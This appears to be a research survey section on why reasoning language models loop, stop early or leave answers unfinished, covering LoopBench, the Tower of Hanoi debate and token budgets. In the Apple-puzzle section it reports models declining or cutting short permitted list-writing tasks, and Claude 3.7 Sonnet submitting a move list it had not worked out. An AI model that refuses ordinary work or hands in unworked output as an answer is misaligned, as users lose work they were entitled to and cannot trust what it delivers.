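*EMO* (2026) describes a different test with two rules. The first looks for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens, and the second looks for a collapse in the share of new tokens in responses longer than 4,000 tokens. The second rule caught 97% of degenerate responses in a calibration set without flagging any normal ones, but it would probably also stop a model that was writing out a large matrix of 0s and 1s. For constructions, it is therefore better to run these tests only on the reasoning and leave out the witness.

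### Loop rates on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. The loop rates below are for six of the models at temperature zero, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

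| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and the loops largely disappeared as the temperature rose. Within each family, smaller models looped more. The Qwen and OpenThinker models showed the same pattern on a set of difficult science questions.

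The two OpenThinker models were trained by distillation, which means that they learned from text written by another model, their teacher QwQ-32B. The smaller OpenThinker model looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly would loop as rarely as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause of loops.

Most models also looped more often on harder problems. The team ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often the model looped on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones.

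Unlike the other models, the two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. The researchers read the responses and found that these models often worked out the answer, began to present it, and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. Models get as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems, and a loop at that stage isn't caused by the mathematics being too hard.

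### One problem, two loops

OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into both kinds of loop on a single AIME problem under greedy decoding. The problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22.

The model started well. Such a number must end in an even digit, and the sum of the digits in odd positions must differ from the sum of those in even positions by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so if those in odd positions add up to S, the difference is 2S − 36. Four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to between 10 and 26, so S can only be 18, and the digits in even positions must also add up to 18.

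The model then fixed the last digit, E, and required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. This mistake forces E to be 0, which isn't one of the digits. The model pointed out the contradiction, went back to the rule for 11, derived S = 18 again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. It did this about five more times in different words.

The model escaped the loop by making a new mistake, which led it to look for three digits that add up to 17 when E is 2. It found all three possibilities: 8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4. It then checked 7 + 6 + 4 again, along with an impossible sum, and repeated that line until the end instead of recording the count and moving on to another value of E.

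Pipis and colleagues then gave the unfinished text to the teacher, QwQ-32B. The teacher found the mistake in all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five from the final loop. A model that rarely loops on its own can thus continue a loop that another model began, and the researchers suspect that the confused text before the loop was part of the cause. When both models continued from the final loop at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that the teacher made progress in 34 of 50 continuations and the student in 10 of 50.

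### Why an easy step beats the right one

Pipis and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why a model would learn to repeat an easy step when its training text usually makes progress. Suppose the training text contains n equally common situations. In situation i, the right next step, aᵢ, follows with probability 1 − p. With probability p, an easy step a₀ follows instead. This easy step, such as restating the problem, is the same in every situation.

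Now suppose the model can't tell the situations apart. It has to use a single set of probabilities, q₀ for the easy step and q₁, …, qₙ for the others, whichever situation it is in. Training favours the probabilities that make the training text most likely, so it maximises

```
p · log q₀  +  ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)
```

while the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one step to another gains nothing, so the rates of change must all be equal:

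```
p / q₀  =  ((1 − p)/n) / q₁  =  …  =  ((1 − p)/n) / qₙ
```

Each probability is therefore proportional to its coefficient in the first formula. The coefficients already add up to 1, so q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The easy step has probability p, and the remaining 1 − p is split equally among the n hard steps.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each hard step has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the easy step, even though the right step appears more than twice as often in the training text. The same happens with only three hard steps, since 0.7/3 is less than 0.3. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model repeats it forever.

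"Forever" assumes that the choice depends only on the current situation, but a real model can also use everything it has written so far, and might detect the repetition. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on mazes. Each maze has a start, a junction and five corridors, one of which leads to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right corridor requires tracing it through a shuffled list of connections, which models of this type are known to learn badly.

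At temperature zero, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, while picking a corridor at random would succeed in 20%. With shorter corridors, the model learned to choose the right one and the loops disappeared. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, for which the team retrained the models after Taehyun Kim pointed out a fault in the maze training. The correction changed some details but not the main conclusions.

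The trace above only partly fits this account. The final loop looks like a preference for easy steps, since the model kept rechecking sums it had already found. In the first loop, the model moved forward each time but always made the same mistake.

### Small errors that recur

Pipis and colleagues explain that other pattern with a second mechanism, in which no step is hard to learn. They changed the training walks so that each one followed a randomly chosen corridor to the end. If the goal wasn't there, the walk returned to the start and again followed a corridor chosen at random from all five. A perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of 0.2.

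The trained model came close, with errors of up to about 0.05, but it tended to favour the same corridor on every visit to the junction. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option, however small its lead. It entered the favoured corridor nearly 12 times per maze on average and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

The model's errors are correlated over time even when it is not copying its own earlier choices. Its second-ranked choice also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, and copying cannot explain this because greedy decoding never selects the second-ranked choice.

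This loop is easy to prevent in the maze. The team changed the training walks so that the probability of entering a corridor dropped by 0.1 once a walk had entered it. The model then never entered the same corridor twice under greedy decoding, and it solved every maze.

### Why a higher temperature leaves answers long

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, where the easy step has probability 0.3 and each of five hard steps has 0.14, the model eventually leaves the loop at both T = 0.2 and T = 1, but it does so on about 10% of visits at T = 0.2 and 70% at T = 1.

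But just one of the five exits is right, and even at T = 1 the model takes it on only 14% of visits. If every wrong exit leads back to the same place, the model needs about seven visits on average to take the right one, compared with 1.4 for a model that takes it with probability 0.7. Raising the temperature ends the repetition but doesn't help the model identify the right step.

In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes went down wrong corridors, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner's averaged 25. With the second mechanism, where the errors are small, both averaged about 30 steps. The AIME results look more like the first case, because at high temperatures the OpenThinker students rarely looped but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

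### LoopBench: repeated digits and repeated sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark designed to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote its 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, shortest paths on a grid with obstacles, and puzzles about who can deduce what. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

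The researchers count two kinds of loop. A number loop is a block of digits that repeats until the copies fill more than 500 tokens. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that repeats more than a set number of times. The table gives the share of the 700 problems on which a model looped. The open-weight models ran at temperature 0.6, and Gemini and Claude ran at their default settings with thinking on.

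| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
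| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

On AIME 2025, none of the models looped on more than 10% of problems at these settings. Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, while number loops also occur in models without reasoning training, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Raising the temperature reduced both kinds of loop in most models, but not equally. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61% of problems at temperature 0.1 to 4% at 1.0, while number loops fell only from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4's reasoning model, number loops rose from 20% to 39%.

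The sample problems in the paper cast some doubt on what these rates mean. One is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes them one per token has produced a number loop by the benchmark's definition. Duan and colleagues chose the threshold of 500 on the grounds that no problem needs more digits than that, but this one needs 700 decimal places.

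Two other samples have no solution. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), where each move changes one coordinate by 1 and points whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 are forbidden, apart from the two ends. The sum starts at 0, ends at 36 and changes by 1 with every move, so any path must pass through a point with sum 3, which is forbidden. In the other, sixteen logicians stand in a square grid, and each can see the other numbers in their own row and column. They hear that every row adds up to 50. Any of them could find their own number at once by subtracting the three others in the row from 50, but according to the puzzle, nobody can do so for 35 rounds.

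These are only two of seven samples, so they don't show how many of the 700 problems are flawed. But some of the statement loops may come from models searching for something that doesn't exist. A model should then say that the problem is impossible, as with the impossible requests in BrokenMath, so looping is still a failure. However, such loops are weaker evidence about how models behave on hard but solvable problems.

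### From circling ideas to repeated words

In the statement loops that Duan and colleagues examined, the model began repeating ideas before it repeated wording. They took the model's internal state for each sentence, sorted these states into 200 groups and followed the sequence of groups. The sequence settled into a cycle while the sentences were still worded differently, early enough for a detector to raise an alarm. The trace of OpenThinker3-1.5B shows the same order, with repeated contradictions first and one repeated line at the end.

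Many of the sentences in the circling phase express doubt and begin with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe". These words also introduce useful corrections, so they don't indicate a loop on their own, but they were unusually frequent just before a loop began. Number loops instead start when a long calculation produces a run of similar digits, such as the zeros in a decimal expansion, and that run comes to dominate the recent text.

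Once a loop has begun, it tends to reinforce itself. When a model chooses its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token affects the choice. Duan and colleagues found that in loops, most of the weight goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, forming a V-shaped pattern. When the recent text consists of copies of one passage, the model draws mainly on those copies, which makes another copy more likely. They measured attention but did not alter it, so the repetition could be causing part of the pattern.

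Pipis and colleagues tested this more directly with their mazes. In both their AIME traces, the probability of the model's top choice rose towards 1 once the final loop had started. They reproduced this in the maze by making one training walk in a thousand shuttle endlessly between the start and the junction. At first the model behaved almost as before, but the more often it had gone back to the start, the more likely it was to go back again, until another return was almost certain. In one setting, at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns per maze rose from 6 to 34. So a tiny amount of repetitive training text can be enough to keep a loop going.

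### Whether larger models loop less

The two studies appear to disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues report that they do. Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and argue that loops come from how models generate text, not from limited capacity. They point to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, which looped on 15% of LoopBench problems, half the rate of Qwen3-32B.

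But that comparison is between model families that were trained differently. Within a family, the LoopBench results partly agree with Pipis and colleagues. In both families in the table above, statement loops become less common as models get larger. The Qwen3 total stays flat only because number loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. Number loops also rise with size at the other two temperatures. The paper doesn't explain this rise. Larger models may carry long calculations further and so write longer runs of digits, some of which could be correct.

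Larger model size probably helps against loops in reasoning, which are the main kind on contest problems, but probably doesn't reliably help against loops in digits. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* adds some support for the claim about reasoning loops. Among failed greedy attempts at AIME 2025, it finds them in 83% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% for a related 7-billion-parameter model. With sampling, the figures are 48% and 38%.

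The studies also differed in whether they penalized repetition. Duan and colleagues ran the open-weight models with a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, while Pipis and colleagues used none. A penalty can hide a loop without fixing its cause. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) describes a stronger penalty that cut the rate of loops in very long texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38% at temperature 1, but the judged quality of the texts hardly changed.

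### Loops in the models of 2026

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four of Google's Gemma 4 models, the family whose 31B model came last in ComBench. They asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of a television series, and ran each model 64 times in each mode at temperature 0.7.

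With reasoning on, the 31B model, the largest of the four, looped in 13 of 64 attempts, and each of the others looped in 6. With reasoning off, the 31B model looped once and the others looped between 4 and 8 times. The largest model therefore did not loop less than the others with reasoning on, at least on these eight prompts.

Some of these loops look like ordinary lists. When asked to list the constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88, still numbering the lines correctly. To catch this, Lazaridis and colleagues had to write a separate rule that flags four lines in a row with the same content.

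With budgets of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models also got into what the paper calls doom looping. They corrected the same uncertain fact again and again, sometimes stating that they were looping and would start over. The detector caught the attempts that ended in verbatim repetition but missed those that kept changing the wording until the budget ran out. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the fact they were trying to recall, in which case rewording could not have settled it.

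Other recent models loop far less. *Jais 3* (2026) presents six open models for Arabic, released in November, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. After extra training against repetition and further reinforcement learning, the models looped in 0.2% to 1.1% of responses on the developers' own test. Developers choose their own prompts and detectors, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for Gemma.

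Companies publish little about loops in their strongest models. The closest account is a passage on "answer thrashing" in the system card that Anthropic released for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model tries to write a particular word or number, writes something else, points out the error and then makes it again. According to a summary, *Answer Thrashing*, this happened in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although its reasoning had led to 405 or 810. The model usually recovers, so this is a milder failure than the loops above. The rate covers all transcripts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens on the hardest mathematical tasks.

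### What carries over to constructions

None of these experiments measured loops while a model searched for a mathematical object. The calculation by Pipis and colleagues applies only when a model can't tell several possible next steps apart and has an easy step that leads back to the same place. Searches for objects often meet both conditions. In the Nordic square problem, a solver has to decide which cells to mark, many choices look equally good at first, and restating the rules is always possible. If the account is right, loops should become more common as the number of similar-looking choices grows. Nobody has tested this on constructions, and a model that knows a general formula avoids these choices.

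A closer parallel to the collapsed list of constellations could arise in MathConstruct problems that ask for a fixed number of different examples, such as the 32 pairs of integers described earlier. If a model filled the last places with copies of one pair, its list would fail the test for distinct pairs. Here too a formula would help, because the model would calculate each new pair instead of recalling it.

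How often a model loops depends on its settings as well as the task. In the AIME experiments, models looped most at low temperatures, and the MathConstruct and ComBench runs used higher ones. MathConstraint used temperature zero, and many answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hit the length limit. Its results don't show whether the models were looping or still making progress when they were cut off.

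## Answers that end before the object is delivered

An unfinished answer is a response that ends before giving the complete object. Some responses are cut off at the length limit, and most benchmarks score these zero, whether the model was stuck in a loop or one line short of a valid object. Models also stop well before the limit, sometimes after writing that the task is too long.

### Four endings and one score

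In the problem of the 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3, an answer could end without a matrix in four ways:

- exhausted budget: the text breaks off in the sixth row, or during the reasoning, because the model has used all its tokens
- early stop: the model writes two rows, adds that the rest would take too long, and leaves most of its budget unused
- sketch: the model recommends a function of i and j that is zero when i = j and splits into three products, but never picks one
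- abstention: the model writes that it looked for a matrix and did not find one

A verifier returns 0 in all four cases because it has no object to test. Some graders make finer distinctions. MathConstraint counts the answers that hit the length limit, ComBench can give a sketch some credit for its proof, and First Proof's third batch penalised false proofs but not partial results that were acknowledged as partial.

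A score of zero doesn't show what would help the model. A larger token budget might let it finish the matrix that broke off in row six, but would not help a model that left its budget unused. The sketch here is most of the solution, since anyone who follows it will soon try (i − j)². A model can also score zero after finding a valid object in its reasoning, if it runs out of tokens before copying the object into the answer.

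### More effort, fewer objects

The clearest current measurement comes from the Endless Exam. Muhan Zhang ran five models at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Both settings had the same limit of 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and a model that reached it got no second try. The last column below is the average r of the valid objects alone, calculated from the score and the number of valid objects.

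| Model | Effort | Overall score | Valid objects, of 69 | Average r when valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | medium → high | 71.90 → 43.73 | 59 → 36 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium → high | 66.70 → 69.81 | 61 → 57 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → high | 75.34 → 91.90 | 68 → 69 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → high | 16.70 → 34.85 | 39 → 47 | 0.30 → 0.51 |
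| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | low → high | 37.11 → 44.90 | 54 → 52 | 0.47 → 0.60 |

At high effort, Fable 5.1 gave no valid object for 33 problems, and on 32 of them it ran out of tokens. The objects it finished were as good on average as those it produced at medium effort. So its score fell because it finished fewer answers, though the 36 problems it completed may have been easier than the rest.

Every reference object was short enough to fit within the token budget. Muhan Zhang wrote out an object matching the reference for every problem, and the longest took 77,528 tokens. Fable 5.1 lost most of its points on the 39 problems without a published record, where its average r fell from 0.82 to 0.36. The longest reference object for those problems took 19,149 tokens. These lengths are approximate because models split text into tokens differently, but they leave more than 100,000 tokens for reasoning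 on each of the 39 problems.

Chance also affected which answers were finished. At each setting, Fable 5.1 gave a valid answer to one of the four problems about Shannon codes, but it was a different problem each time. So some of the 28-point drop might disappear on a second run.

Extra effort does not always leave more answers unfinished. GPT-6 Astra gave valid objects for nearly every problem at both settings, and they were better at high effort. Muhan Zhang also tried a still higher setting on 25 smaller problems. Astra's average r on these rose from 0.87 to 1.01 to 1.06 across the three settings, and every answer was valid. Opus 5.5 finished fewer answers at high effort, but its better objects slightly more than made up for the loss.

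Whether an unfinished attempt earns credit also depends on the scoring rule. In the runs with code and web access, a model saved its object to a file, and the verifier tested whatever was there when time ran out. In one problem, the model had to choose as few six-element blocks as possible from 30 points so that any three points lie together in some block. Opus 5.5 was still working at the two-hour limit, but it had already saved a design of 225 blocks, which equals the published record and earned full marks. Under the rules for the runs without tools, an interrupted attempt would have scored zero.

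### Good ideas dropped too soon

A model can run out of tokens without repeating itself if it keeps starting over. In the matrix problem, a model might write down (i − j)², doubt that the rank is small enough, and turn to random matrices without expanding the square. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed direction 418% more often. That is 3.25 times as many tokens but 5.18 times as many changes, so the model wrote roughly a third less text on each idea in wrong answers.

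These figures alone don't show that changing direction causes failure, because a model that doesn't understand a problem will also try one idea after another. To separate the two explanations, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* checked the abandoned ideas and found that, in wrong answers, a notable share of the first few were correct. So the models sometimes had a usable idea and left it, though they might still have failed to carry it through.

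*SmartSwitch* (2025) found that underthinking becomes more common on harder problems and occurs more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) trains models on pairs of continuations from the same promising idea, rewarding the one that completes the idea rather than the one that switches to something else.

Switching is often right, because a model that never switched would waste its budget on bad ideas. These studies also concern problems with known answers, such as math contest problems. The nearest evidence for constructions is HorizonMath's rough keyword count of strategy changes.

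### Move lists that outgrow the budget

Some objects are too long for a model to write out in full, however well it reasons. The standard example is the list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The n − 1 smaller disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move again onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

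Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counts about ten tokens per move, which gives these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

A budget of 128,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks but not 14, and a budget of 64,000 is enough for 12. If the model drafts the whole list once in its reasoning and then copies it out, each limit drops by one disk.

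A model stuck in a loop can use up its token budget on a puzzle of any size. Duan and colleagues show a model repeating a single sentence about a Tower of Hanoi variant with 18 disks, in which the number of times the i-th disk moves must equal the i-th Fibonacci number. This variant has no solution because the first two Fibonacci numbers are both 1, so two disks must each reach the target peg in a single move. The smaller disk has to move first, and the larger one can't then be placed on top of it.

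### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, the Tower of Hanoi became the centre of a public argument about whether language models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. Besides Hanoi, these were Blocks World, where the solver restacks blocks, and two others:

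- Checker Jumping: swap a row of n red checkers with a row of n blue ones, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there

Each problem asks the model to construct a list of moves. A simulator checked the lists and rejected any with an invalid move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with a budget of 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each problem size.

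In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and the models began to fail at seven or eight. On River Crossing, Claude never got past the fourth of the 11 crossings needed for three pairs. Putting the algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made little difference.

The models also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles got larger, then began to shrink just before accuracy collapsed, even though most of the budget was unused. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

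They also saw Claude do the opposite of underthinking. When a puzzle was too hard for it, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its reasoning on that solution.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but the first version of the paper included puzzles that large. The main text gave the boat's capacity as three, but a reader pointed out that the appendix seemed to restrict that capacity to five pairs or fewer, so it isn't certain that the team used it for the larger puzzles. The revised paper drops those puzzles and argues that the finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

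Lawsen's main objection was about length. In a replication on Twitter, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". But Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the lists reached the 64,000-token limit. The list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. The objection therefore became that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's paper, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Gary Marcus cited this in Apple's defence in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. This does not settle whether the paper's criticisms are right, because anyone can check its token arithmetic, and its point about the boat that holds three people is correct.

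A rerun of the Hanoi test in Lawrence Chan's *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) gives better evidence of early stopping. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then submitted a wrong list of moves without working it out. The newer Claude Opus 4 often declined to write the list. Chan considers this good judgement, since a person would also write a program instead of a thousand moves. That is a fair description of Opus 4's refusals, but it is harder to defend Claude 3.7 Sonnet for submitting a list it had not worked out.

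In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake usually comes early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. This rules out the hard limit as the cause, but not Chan's explanation, because a list written without reasoning would probably go wrong early too. Their filtering may also matter, because they analysed only responses in the required format, which included careless lists but may have excluded open refusals.

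A small, constant chance of error on each move could also produce what looks like a sudden collapse, without any failure of reasoning or decision to stop. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to about one error in 150 moves. At that rate, it would solve seven disks 43% of the time, nine disks 3% and ten disks 0.1%. Half of all ten-disk attempts would contain a mistake by about move 104, close to what Apple found. The fit is rough, however. With eight disks, the first mistake came earlier than this rate predicts, and with 12 disks, Claude went wrong before move 50.

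Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choices cause the errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and the collapse came slightly sooner. But a model can still make mistakes at temperature zero when the wrong token is the most likely one.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that errors accumulate. Models had to give the first c moves of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, whose labels were shuffled so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in line with a formula for many small random errors. Accumulated errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing, where models went wrong within a few moves. That puzzle requires a search, whereas each Hanoi move follows from a rule.

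### Reruns of the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection that models fail on long answers because they reach the output limit. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still failed from about eight disks, where its reasoning per request also became shorter. Each answer was short, so the output limit could not have caused the failures. Accumulated errors could have, because splitting the list of moves doesn't reduce the total number.

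They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair struggled with four or more disks. They rarely broke a rule, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

On River Crossing, the result changed completely once the puzzles were solvable. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. The large case has an easy method in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Each pair stays together, so no rule can be broken, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works and the model has to search. As with cap sets in the Endless Exam, whether a general method was available mattered more than the puzzle's size.

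Later studies of Hanoi disagree mainly because their set-ups differ. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut short, so length was not the main obstacle there either. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work into small steps and solves the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again reports a sharp collapse on Hanoi. These tests all predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

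### Short descriptions of long objects

A model can avoid the length limit if the task accepts a description from which a program can produce the object. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. The list itself would take about 330,000. In Python, the whole solution fits in five lines:

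```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

A formula can also specify an object without listing its entries, as (i − j)² does for a matrix of any size. For a code, a few generating rows can specify all the strings. One Endless Exam problem asks for as many strings of 64 digits as possible, each digit 0, 1 or 2, such that any three strings have a position where all three digits differ. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, submitted ten rows, or 640 digits. Adding multiples of these rows modulo 3 gives 59,049 strings, which would take nearly 3.8 million digits to write out. The verifier checks the condition algebraically, without listing the strings.

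A format for short descriptions can also limit the size of the object a model submits. In that problem, the accepted formats can describe at most 531,441 strings. Opus 5.5 reached this number with tools, so finding a larger code would not have raised its score. The verifier also needs a time limit, since a submitted description might take too long to expand.

Some tasks don't accept a short description of the object. MathConstruct's parser, for example, accepts only an object written out in full. Apple's team deliberately excluded programs, arguing that standard ones for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one would not show that a model can carry out the steps. They compare this to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand although software could do it. Chan replies that people also use tools, and that it makes more sense to judge a model with a code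 interpreter. The two sides are partly measuring different skills, because a correct program shows that the model knows the method but not that it can follow it for thousands of steps, as a correct list would.

For other objects, no short description exists. A graph on 100 vertices is a choice of which of the 4,950 pairs of vertices to join, so there are 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ such graphs, and writing one down directly takes 4,950 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than graphs, so in any format, fewer than one graph in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than that. If a problem's only solutions are among the remaining graphs, the model has to write one out almost in full.

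## Whether such output shows that a task is beyond the model

When a model repeats itself, cites a lemma that doesn't exist or stops before giving the object, one could argue that the task is beyond it. The argument is that models produce such output more often on tasks where their competence is low, so the output is evidence of low competence on this task, and the task is therefore beyond the model.

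Most studies support the empirical claim about frequency. If it holds, such output is evidence that a task is beyond the model, though the evidence may be weak. It does not establish that conclusion, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt or at a different setting.

### How much a long answer tells us

Much of the research measures length, because a program can count tokens and because loops and abandoned searches both make an answer long. An invented example shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose a model fails 40% of its tasks. Half of its failures are long, but only a tenth of its successes are. For 100 tasks, this gives:

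| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Solved | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Long answers fail in 20 of 26 cases (77%), compared with 20 of 74 (27%) for short answers. Length is a useful warning sign here, but half of the failures are short answers.

How well a long answer predicts failure also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the model fails only 5% of its tasks and everything else stays the same. Then 1,000 tasks give 25 long failures and 95 long successes, so only 21% of long answers are failures. If the model fails 90% of its tasks, 98% of long answers are failures, but so are 83% of short ones.

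Studies usually use a number called AUROC to report how well a sign separates failures from successes. For length, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed answer is longer than a randomly chosen successful one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the failed answer is long and the successful one short with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and they tie with probability 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

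### Repetition and invention as fallbacks

The idea that loops and false claims have a common cause goes back to *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a model that lacks the knowledge to continue falls back on inventing facts, restating earlier text in slightly different words, or repeating that text exactly. On this account, stronger models rely more on invention and weaker ones on repetition.

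The main test uses 95 questions that each have at most 15 correct answers. A typical prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and then gives the number 1. Only five colours are correct, so a model that fills all 25 places must invent or repeat the rest. The team ran models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families under greedy decoding and marked each item as correct, invented or repeated.

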